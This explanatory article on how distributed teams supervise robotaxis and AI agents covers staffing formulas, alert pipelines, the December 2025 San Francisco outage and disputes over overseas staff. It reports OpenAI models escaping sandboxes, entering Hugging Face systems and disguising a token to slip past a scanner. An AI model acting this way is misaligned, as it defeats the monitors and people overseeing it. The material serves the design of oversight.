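# How distributed human teams supervise deployed AI systems in real time: staffing, alerts and handovers

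## What real-time supervision by a distributed team involves

In real-time supervision, people watch an automated system while it runs and can change what it does in time to prevent harm. At a robotaxi company, an employee in a distant office looks through the cameras of a car that has stopped behind a fallen branch and suggests a way around it. At an AI laboratory, an engineer gets an alarm at three in the morning about a software agent (a program built on an AI model that carries out long tasks on its own) and shuts the agent down. Both are remote supervisors, people who oversee a system from another place and can advise, correct or stop it. Because such systems run day and night and in many places at once, the work usually falls to a distributed team, whose members sit in different cities, work different shifts and sometimes have different employers.

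Researchers treat real-time supervision as one part of human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight is deliberate, someone must be assigned and trained to do it, so a bystander who happens to notice a fault does not count. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement creates only an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

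### Testing, supervision and audit

People can be involved when a system is designed, while it runs, and when its failures are reviewed. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) note in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that "oversight" in its narrower sense usually means the work done while the system runs.

Testing before release shows how a system behaves in conditions the testers chose, which never quite match actual use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one trial, the model was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which asked for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off outside networks, blocked access to GitHub. Earlier models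 had given up at this point, but this one found a weakness in the sandbox after an hour and posted the results there anyway. A supervisor watching live would have had that hour to step in. OpenAI's evaluations before deployment had missed failures of this kind. The company paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

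Audits happen later than real-time supervision and protect different people. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is doing real-time oversight. A designer who reviews results from many patients, finds that the model's accuracy has drifted and retrains it is doing what they call systemic oversight. A compliance officer may also order retraining to enforce a regulation or a contract. Retraining helps future patients, but only the radiologist can help the patient whose report needs correcting. The radiologist can also report the problem to the developers, which is how many systemic reviews would begin.

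### A robotaxi fleet and an AI laboratory

Waymo runs robotaxis, cars that carry passengers without a human driver. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car that needs information sends a request to a human agent, and the driving software can use or reject the agent's advice. This is called remote assistance, and the car continues to drive itself throughout. In remote driving, a person controls the steering and speed from a distance, and Waymo states that its service does not rely on remote drivers. In February 2026, the cars gave over 400,000 rides a week, with about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. An Event Response Team, based only in the United States, coordinates with emergency services and manages the procedure after a collision. All of this information comes from Waymo itself.

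In July 2026, software agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations bypassed the restrictions that isolated them from the internet and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The investigators' output may become an alert, a signal that a monitored system may need human attention. The most serious alerts are sent as pages, which go to a named person who must respond immediately, at any hour. These pages go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can soon show that the alert is a false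 alarm. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also describes layers of automated review followed by a human response.

Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns models in training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate settings with different safeguards, so a procedure for research runs may not cover customer sessions.

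### Three ways of working

In continuous watching, the supervisor keeps a live view of the system for as long as it runs. According to Waymo's post, aircraft dispatchers actively monitor a flight for its whole duration, so Waymo rejects the comparison with its own agents. A person who watches continuously can notice trouble that nobody thought to write a rule for. But people are poor at long stretches of passive monitoring, as Gaube and colleagues point out, and their attention fades when nothing happens. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a related trade-off from older research on automation, in which supervisors either drift towards accepting whatever the machine produces or end up doing everything themselves.

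Some supervisors step in only when the system sends a request, as Waymo's human agents do. They attend only to cars whose software has detected a difficulty, so a few people can serve many cars. The weakness is that a car sends no request when its software misreads a scene with high confidence.

In alert-based supervision, a separate monitor detects a possible problem and notifies a person. That person may be an on-call responder, who does not watch continuously but must answer pages during an assigned period. OpenAI has good reason to prefer alerts to relying on the model's own requests. In another case from its July account, a scanner blocked its long-running model from using an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them when the program ran. A supervisor who relied on requests from the model would have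 missed this. Alerts fail, however, when the monitor is not running or cannot detect the problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools.

### Roles, and the difference between one overseer and a team

The first-line supervisor takes each request or alert as it arrives and settles most cases alone. A specialist with deeper knowledge or extra certification takes the cases the first line cannot settle; at Waymo this is the Event Response Team. Passing a problem to someone with more expertise or authority is called escalation. In a serious incident, an incident commander, a title taken from the emergency services, coordinates everybody else by assigning tasks and keeping track of what the team knows, and leaves the repair work to others. OpenAI's August post lists the teams that receive a page but does not mention an incident commander.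 Somebody must also have permission to stop the system and a working control to do it with.

Gaube and colleagues stress that one person may fill several of these roles. At a small company, the engineer who gets the alarm may also diagnose the fault and shut the system down.

Whether one person can do the whole job depends on whether they can meet four requirements, which Ditz and colleagues take from earlier research. An overseer needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the system and the effects of intervening, and causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does. They also need self-control, which can fail through fatigue or threats, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. Poor working conditions can weaken those intentions.

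A lone overseer has to satisfy all four at once. A team can divide them, so that a domain expert judges a doubtful output while an engineer holds the controls, and it can cover a night shift that would exhaust one person. But the person who understands a problem may then not be the one who can stop the system. Gaube and colleagues therefore count coordination as part of the capability to intervene, along with authority, skill and willingness. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. That finding comes from filling in a template, and neither paper tested teams against single overseers. The warning is still plausible, because two overseers may each expect the other to act, even though adding a second looks like an obvious improvement.

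### The response time budget

A capable, authorised supervisor can still be too late. The response time budget is the time available between the start of a problem and the point at which intervention is too late. A team spends that time in six stages:

response time = detection + notification + acknowledgement + diagnosis + decision + action

An intervention has six stages, and it is in time only if their total length is shorter than the time budget. Detection lasts from the start of the problem until the system or its monitor registers it. Notification is the time taken to deliver the request or alert, and acknowledgement is the wait until somebody takes it up. During diagnosis, that person works out what is happening. Decision is the time taken to choose a response, including any time spent getting permission. Action lasts until the command takes effect.

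The numbers in these two examples are invented. A robotaxi has stopped in its lane behind a delivery van, and after 90 seconds the queue behind it will block a junction. A software agent has found a password and is copying files from a server it should not be accessing, which will take five minutes.

| Stage | Stopped robotaxi (invented) | Fast software agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 s | 600 s |
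| Notification | 1 s | 5 s |
| Acknowledgement | 15 s | 60 s |
| Diagnosis | 30 s | 240 s |
| Decision | 5 s | 75 s |
| Action | 4 s | 20 s |
| **Total** | **65 s** | **1,000 s** |
| **Budget** | **90 s** | **300 s** |

For the robotaxi, diagnosis takes nearly half the total time, because the agent has to look through the cameras and judge whether the van is about to move. Network delay matters little. Waymo reports a median one-way latency between the car and the supervisor of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Staffing matters much more, because if every agent is busy and acknowledgement takes 45 seconds instead of 15, the total rises to 95 seconds and the junction is blocked.

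For the software agent, detection accounts for most of the delay. The hypothetical monitor checks each agent's record every 20 minutes, so a problem goes undetected for ten minutes on average, and by then the files have been gone for five. Faster human responses would not help. Even with instant detection, human and technical delays would total 400 seconds, with only 300 seconds available. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need containment built in beforehand.

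Human teams can still have hours to respond when the software they supervise is fast. OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident through its newer monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it ran the test, so the 30-minute figure may make the monitors look better than they are. The 30 hours are stronger evidence because they come from the original course of events, and they would have given a human team ample time to respond.

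In a later incident, most of the delay came after detection. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, Business Today reports. The run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to confusion over whether it should have been stopped. Diagnosis, decision and action took nearly nine-tenths of the total time, so faster detection would have saved at most 15 minutes.

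OpenAI has since shortened the action stage. Its *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. As CIOL observes, those 35 seconds start only once a person or an automated system has given the instruction, and OpenAI has published no independent results on how the system performs. Control Room would have spared the September team a manual shutdown, but the team would still have had to decide whether to shut the run down.

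### False alarms, misses and the safe fallback state

A false alarm is an alert without a real problem, and a miss is a real problem that produces no alert. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants intervention. Requiring less evidence reduces misses but increases false alarms. Engineers track false alarms with precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, and misses with recall, the share of real problems that produce an alert. Requests for help can go wrong in the same ways, as when a car requests help it does not need or drives on when it should have requested help.

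Misses and false alarms both lengthen the response time. After a miss, the detection stage never ends unless a person happens to notice the problem. A false alarm occupies a supervisor for a full diagnosis, so a real alert behind it waits longer for acknowledgement. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, OpenAI tunes its first screening layer to catch as many risks as possible and accepts some false alarms in return. It also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes this layer for further review, in case the layer missed something.

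Designers have to decide in advance what a system does when it cannot continue and no human answers in time. The condition it enters is its safe fallback state. A vehicle might stop at the roadside, while a software agent might lose access to the model that generates its next step. Under Control Room, every research job needs current authorisation to obtain model output, and all requests are denied if Control Room itself becomes unavailable. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes this design as "fail-closed". A stopped job may keep running as a program, according to CIOL, but it gets no further output from the model.

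A good fallback limits the harm done while a supervisor diagnoses a problem. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can pause a session before alerting the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. If the invented file-copying agent had been paused within 20 seconds, the supervisor's four minutes of diagnosis would only have delayed its work. However, each false alarm also halts legitimate work. OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to interrupt less.

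How safe the fallback is also depends on where the system is and what it is doing when it stops. A stopped car is usually harmless at the kerb but not across the exit of a fire station. An agent halted halfway through altering a database may leave it in a worse condition than if it had finished or never started. If a fleet stops whenever it loses contact with its supervisors, an attacker can also stop it by cutting the connection. Ditz and colleagues argue that human oversight gives attackers a new target, and the threats they model include denial of service, the deliberate blocking of a system or its communications.

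## How many people are needed

One person can supervise several automated systems only because each runs without help for part of the time. Fan-out is the number of systems that one person can supervise adequately. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) estimated it for robots from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a system runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person then takes to get it going again.

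### Fan-out

Suppose a supervisor has just finished helping one robot. The robot will run for NT before it needs help again, and meanwhile the supervisor can help NT/IT others, one after another. Counting the first robot as well gives

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Assuming that a robotaxi drives for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of advice, one supervisor can handle 60 cars (a fan-out of 60), so a fleet of 3,000 would keep 50 supervisors busy.

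Fan-out depends on what counts as running "acceptably". It is obvious that a stopped car needs help, but a software agent that goes wrong in the middle of a long task may look exactly like one that is doing well. The agent's neglect time therefore depends on how long its owners are willing to leave it unchecked. If each check takes ten minutes, the same agent has a fan-out of 13 when its owners accept two hours between checks, but only 4 when they accept half an hour.

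The formula also leaves out the time that systems spend waiting for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied one operator in charge of several uncrewed aircraft and added waiting time (WT) to the denominator:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

An aircraft may wait because the operator is working out the situation, is dealing with another aircraft, or has not noticed that it needs attention. If the robotaxi above waits an average of 30 seconds each time it needs help, its fan-out drops from 60 to about 40. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, waiting lowered the predicted number of aircraft by up to 67%, and the operator's loss of awareness was the main cause. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator handled only exceptions, waiting cut the prediction by 36%.

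People also get worse at the job as they get busier. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight, with 8, 12 or 16 to supervise at once. At 16, their performance and situational awareness both fell significantly. The researchers suggested that performance can be expected to decay once operators are busy more than 70% of the time.

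Both studies used simulations in which one person kept track of a fixed set of vehicles. Waymo's agents do not follow particular cars, so they have less to keep track of, but they start each request without context. The 70% threshold may not apply exactly, but it is still a good reason not to plan for supervisors to be busy every minute of the shift.

### Queues and pools

Fan-out is an average, but requests arrive irregularly. Fifty supervisors could handle 50 one-minute requests every minute if each new request arrived just as somebody became free. In practice, several cars send requests in the same second and then none does for a while, so sometimes cars wait and at other times supervisors sit idle. Call centres have the same problem, and many plan their staffing with Erlang C, a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges.

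The calculation starts from the offered load, which is the request rate multiplied by the average handling time. This gives the average number of supervisors that the requests keep busy. Assume 3,000 vehicles, one request per vehicle per hour and one minute per request. Then 50 requests arrive each minute, and the offered load is 50. With N agents and an offered load of A, the share of requests that have to wait is

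P(wait) = X / (X + S)

X = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

S = the sum of A^k / k! for k from 0 to N − 1

S measures how likely it is that at least one agent is free, and X measures how likely it is that all of them are busy. For requests that have to queue, the average wait is the handling time divided by (N − A). The table applies the formula to the assumed fleet. Its last column uses 15 seconds because the earlier robotaxi example allowed that long for acknowledgement.

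| Agents on duty (assumed fleet) | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait of those requests | Requests that wait over 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 in one pool | 71% | 0.5% | 3 s | under 0.01% |
| 60 in one pool | 83% | 12% | 6 s | 1% |
| 55 in one pool | 91% | 38% | 12 s | 11% |
| 51 in one pool | 98% | 84% | 60 s | 65% |
| Two separate pools of 35 | 71% | 4% | 6 s | 0.3% |

With 60 agents, only one request in a hundred would wait longer than 15 seconds, which might satisfy a manager who looked only at waiting times. But the agents would be busy 83% of the time, well past the Navy study's threshold. The formula doesn't account for this workload, because it assumes that agents are as quick and accurate at the end of a hectic hour as when they first sit down.

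The last row matters most to a distributed team. Splitting 70 agents into two pools, each serving half the cars, makes a wait about eight times as likely, even though the total staff and workload are unchanged, because a car in one half can wait while an agent in the other half is idle. Any rule that restricts which requests an agent may take, whether by city, language or certificate, splits the pool in this way. A company whose agents work in several countries, as Waymo's do, gets the full benefit of its staff numbers only if any free agent can take any request. Allowing this isn't always wise, since an agent who knows a city's streets may settle a request faster than one who doesn't.

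Erlang C applies only when the number of agents exceeds the offered load. If requests in the example double, 100 arrive each minute, 70 agents complete 70, and the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting. If demand then returns to normal, the agents can clear only 20 waiting requests a minute, so the queue takes another half hour to empty. In a real fleet, the backlog would grow more slowly as it lengthened, because stopped cars send no new requests. If the surge continued, the backlog would level off at about 900 stopped cars, close to a third of the fleet, each stationary for around 13 minutes.

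### Waymo's ratio and the missing request rate

The example's 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents come from figures Waymo published on 17 February 2026. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent on duty. Unlike fan-out, this staffing ratio does not show whether the supervision was adequate. Some of the 3,000 cars are always parked or charging, so each agent covers fewer than 43 moving cars. The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 people may be answering ordinary requests.

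The ratio has probably changed since February. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reported the larger fleet in August but gave no new count of agents. If Waymo still had 70 people on duty, each would cover about 57 vehicles. At a San Francisco hearing in March, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio, although the company had published the fleet size and the number of agents two weeks before.

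An outsider cannot judge whether 43 vehicles per agent is comfortable or stretched without knowing how often cars ask for help and how long each request takes. In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their cars ask for help, among other questions. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, says all seven companies refused to answer that question. His staff object mainly that the public cannot tell how autonomous the cars are, but without the answer outsiders also cannot check staffing. The example's offered load of 50 could come from one request per car every hour at one minute each, or from one request per car every four hours at four minutes each.

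Waymo's published numbers set an upper limit on remote assistance time per ride. Seventy agents on duty at all hours work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Across 400,000 weekly rides, that is under 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride, including idle time. If a typical request took a minute, the cars could have made at most an average of about two requests per ride. The limit excludes the staff who talk to passengers and the crews who fetch stranded cars.

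### Filling one seat around the clock

Keeping 70 agents on duty at all times requires far more than 70 employees. A year has 8,760 hours. A full-time employee on a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 of them and, after an assumed 35 days of holiday, sickness and training, works about 1,800. Staffing one seat around the clock therefore takes nearly 4.9 people. A 15-minute overlap at each shift change raises that to five.

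By this arithmetic, Waymo needs about 350 full-time employees to fill its 70 seats. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and The Voice of San Francisco both gave 70 as the size of the whole remote workforce, apparently mistaking the number on duty for the number employed.

Offices in distant time zones spare people the night shift but save almost no staff hours. Three sites that each cover eight hours of the day must still cover 8,760 hours a year between them. To fill a single seat, each site would need 1.6 people, which in practice means two, so the total rises from the five needed at one site to six. An AI laboratory that wants one person awake and watching its agents at all times needs five or six trained people before it can put a second person on any shift. On-call rotas need fewer people because their members can sleep or do other work between pages, but they respond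 more slowly.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it may cross and waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, described a spike in these requests and a backlog that held up traffic.

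Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 January, in answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that licenses robotaxi services. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars ran for some hours without notable trouble. Waymo began to call some of them back at about 3 p.m. because its own depots were losing power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and responses took longer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or bring them in.

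The city's records show that a Waymo car delayed firefighters well before Waymo dates any surge in requests. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also submitted for the police, fire and emergency management departments, put the first blocked fire crew at 2:20 p.m. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move the car to let more units in. This one incident does not refute Waymo's claim that the fleet as a whole was coping at that hour.

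Two more emergency crews encountered stopped cars around the peak. At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance set out for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets and came upon a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A fire engine heading to a fire in Chinatown could not get past a car that fully blocked Grant Avenue. Dispatchers called about that car at 5:43, and one was still on hold at 5:53.

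Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, and SFMTA believes dispatchers spent a large majority of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* that the 31 calls "went unanswered", but the city's filing does not support that. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually texted the locations of stuck cars to Waymo's co-chief executive, sending five such messages in three hours according to *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle article reprinted by Mass Transit.

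Demand for help continued after Waymo suspended the service. Reports to the city were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after the company had stopped taking passengers. Cars still had to reach a depot or a parking space, in some cases through the same dark junctions, and some were still carrying passengers. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the March hearing that the company had let trips in progress continue because it wanted riders to reach their destinations.

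#### Counting the stops

At a conference before the commission in January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made a total of 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED and SFCTA both reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of cars in the area.

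More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to move the rest, about 60 vehicles. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 and that first responders moved two. SFMTA counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, and it thinks the true number is higher because emergency crews put their core duties before paperwork.

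Neither Waymo's figures nor the city's show how much harm the backlog itself caused. Waymo points out that its 1,593 stops include cars held up by ordinary traffic, such as at a crowded merge. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis that day, compared with six the previous Saturday, but its count includes only incidents that someone found time to report. The most useful figures are still missing: how many confirmation requests the cars sent, how long the replies took, how many cars stood waiting at junctions and how long the stops lasted. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, listed these gaps in its own filing.

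#### Why the agents fell behind

The published figures suggest that timing may have been a bigger problem than volume. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If the crossings had been spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., there would have been about 11 a minute. The 20 spare agents in the assumed example could have handled that many, even if each crossing took a minute of an agent's time. If the same crossings had all happened within two hours, there would have been nearly 60 a minute, too many for those agents. This estimate is rough because one crossing may have involved several requests and nobody outside Waymo knows how many agents were on duty. But it shows how a team large enough for the day's average load can be overwhelmed within an hour.

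Erlang's formula did not apply that evening, because it assumes that requests arrive independently. On an ordinary day in San Francisco, one car's difficulty does not make a request from another car more likely, but in a power cut hundreds of cars run into the same difficulty at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. Agents who answer requests in order of arrival may waste effort clearing a car to proceed when another stopped car is in front of it. Stopped cars also add to congestion, which can cause more cars to stop. Software agents built on the same model could produce a similar rush of alerts, because they share the model's faults.

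Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the first responder hotline, according to SFCTA. The city's emergency services were also busier than usual that day, with 911 operators taking 3,978 calls against an average of 2,785 and the fire department receiving 801 calls for service against a usual 507. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call to Waymo, so the city was in effect using its own staff to make up for the company's shortage.

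SFMTA reports that in an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. That day, too, Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

### Staffing for a surge

The obvious remedy is to add people. In the assumed example, if requests double, the pool has to grow from 70 agents to about 128 to keep no more than about 0.5% of requests waiting. Most of the extra 58 would have nothing to do on an ordinary day, yet they would have to be trained and at their desks within minutes of a surge starting. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the hearing that the company forecasts demand and can raise the supply of agents to match. According to KQED, Cooper said Waymo had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. The requirement for the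 hotline is stricter, because a California law requires robotaxi companies, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. A company can meet that limit during a surge only if it keeps enough hotline staff to handle one.

Surges are harder to absorb as a fleet grows. An offered load of 50 needs 20 spare agents to keep the share of requests that wait at half a percent, while a load of 100 needs only about 28. A company that doubles its fleet and keeps the same standard for normal conditions will therefore have fewer spare agents per car, but a power cut could produce twice as many requests. For this reason, SFMTA has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to have companies test them in exercises with the city.

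Waymo has focused more on reducing the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that its cars handle dark signals there more decisively. "They don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Jain said (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This avoids requests without keeping anyone on standby. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, when its fleet was small enough for them to be practical.

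Without the confirmations, nobody checks the car's judgment at the junction. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks that trade-off is worthwhile and told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to proceed without the check. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance cites commenters on an internet forum who said they saw Waymo cars drive through dark junctions without stopping that day. This is weak evidence, but it describes the error that the confirmations were meant to prevent. Waymo has published no comparison of crossings with and without a human check.

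A third approach is to take cars off the road before the queue becomes unmanageable. By Waymo's own timeline, it suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged. In the assumed example, with requests doubled and stopped cars sending no new ones, about 750 cars would be stopped by then. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It has also set up a system for prioritizing operational problems, according to SFCTA. An early alert helps only if somebody is ready to suspend a profitable service in response. At 4 p.m. that Saturday, Waymo's press office was still telling the Chronicle that the cars were serving the city.

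These measures are suited to another power cut. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the outage that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. The next large jam came from a much more predictable event, a holiday crowd, and an instruction about dark traffic lights would have been of little use. Small reports that more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that Waymo's cars blocked junctions as the crowd tried to go home, leaving some people stuck behind them for over three hours.

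## Who does the work, where, and under what rules

Most of what outsiders know about the people who supervise driverless vehicles comes from letters that seven companies wrote to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. The companies were answering a critic in public, so they had an incentive to describe strict policies. Waymo also paid for an outside check by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which spent several days at one of Waymo's centres in 2025 and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance.

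### Waymo's sites and tiers

About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. Contractors oversee the Philippine staff under Waymo's direct supervision.

Waymo grades the work by difficulty. For the simplest requests, an agent checks whether a car is occupied or clean, and for harder ones, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. Agents must pass a test for each type of request, and the software sends a request only to someone certified for it. The hardest cases go to the most senior agents, the American Event Response Team, who arrange towing and speak to passengers and police. Those with special training can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, although Waymo wrote in February that nobody had yet done so outside training.

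These certificates divide agents by the work they can do, which matters most in an emergency like the San Francisco power cut. Agents in the Philippines could help with many simple confirmations, but according to Waymo's description, they could not take over from the American team that deals with emergency crews.

If one of the four centres fails, the system automatically reassigns its work to another. Zoox also moves sessions between its centres. It tracks how busy its staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available. Waymo made such a reduction in San Francisco, but late.

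### Qualifications at the other companies

| Company | Where the staff work | Driving licence | Published hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | US | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | About 8 hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch |
| Motional | Las Vegas | US, with a few exceptions | Not given |
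| Nuro | United States | US | Not given |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | US, held for at least three years | 7.5 hours at the desk, at most five days in a row |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | Nine-hour shifts in its examples |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Valid licence | Not given |

A driving licence is most obviously relevant at Tesla, whose operators may drive a car themselves, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort. Elsewhere the staff only give advice. Requiring a licence also lets Aurora check an applicant's driving record, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Motional waives the requirement for a few people who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, apparently because it thinks a person can judge a road scene well without being able to drive.

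Training follows a similar pattern across the industry, moving from classroom teaching to simulation or shadowing and then to supervised live work. Motional's training takes about 60 days. May Mobility's trainees handle live vehicles on private roads before they move to public ones. Waymo recertifies every agent every six months.

The companies differ more in how they treat mistakes. Aurora investigates how an error arose and may then change its tools. May Mobility rebuilds the event as a simulation and counsels the agent, and it dismisses agents for repeated or severe problems. Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification and requires retraining. This policy removes a possibly unsafe agent from the job, but it also gives agents a reason not to report errors that nobody else has noticed. Waymo scores agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could reward haste.

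### The dispute over staff abroad

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, disclosed the Philippine operation at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, called it "completely unacceptable" (Blaze Media, *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents'*, 2026). Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department to investigate (Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

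Markey's office argues first that a Philippine licence cannot replace an American one, because road rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that it continuously verifies its Philippine agents' licences, requires upper-intermediate English and clean driving records, and trains the agents on local road rules. Its spokesperson described the work as mostly answering multiple-choice questions from the car. Training could plausibly close any gap in competence, but neither side has produced error rates for Philippine and American agents. Waymo could publish this comparison, since it measures each agent's correctness.

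Markey's office also cites a case examined by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The office asks whether the agent held a US licence but has no answer, so the case is not evidence against overseas staff. The case does weaken Waymo's broader defence that the car makes its own decisions and can reject bad advice.

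The second objection is about security. Markey warned, in a passage reproduced by Capitol Releases, that hostile actors might physically seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. His office adds that foreign laws may apply there in place of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. Waymo answers that no agent can drive a car, that logging in requires a hardware key, and that each account gives access only to the functions its holder is certified to use. If so, "driver-like control" is an exaggeration. But intruders who forced staff to cooperate could still give many cars false answers, and the school bus case shows that even one false answer can be dangerous. The same attack could happen in Arizona, so Markey's argument depends on foreign centres being easier to seize, and he has offered no evidence that they are.

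He also objects to the communication delay that distance adds and to the loss of American jobs. "It's another thing when the jobs just go completely overseas," he told Peña. Waymo replies that remote agents are a small part of its workforce and that it creates hundreds of local jobs in the cities it serves, including jobs for mechanics, electricians and depot staff. This doesn't explain why the remote jobs have to be abroad. The other six companies keep theirs in the United States, and FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators* reports that a seventh, a trucking developer, has promised to do the same. Waymo's best argument is that, as it expands around the world, it needs staff in several places to provide cover at all hours.

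### Shifts, on-call rotas and time zones
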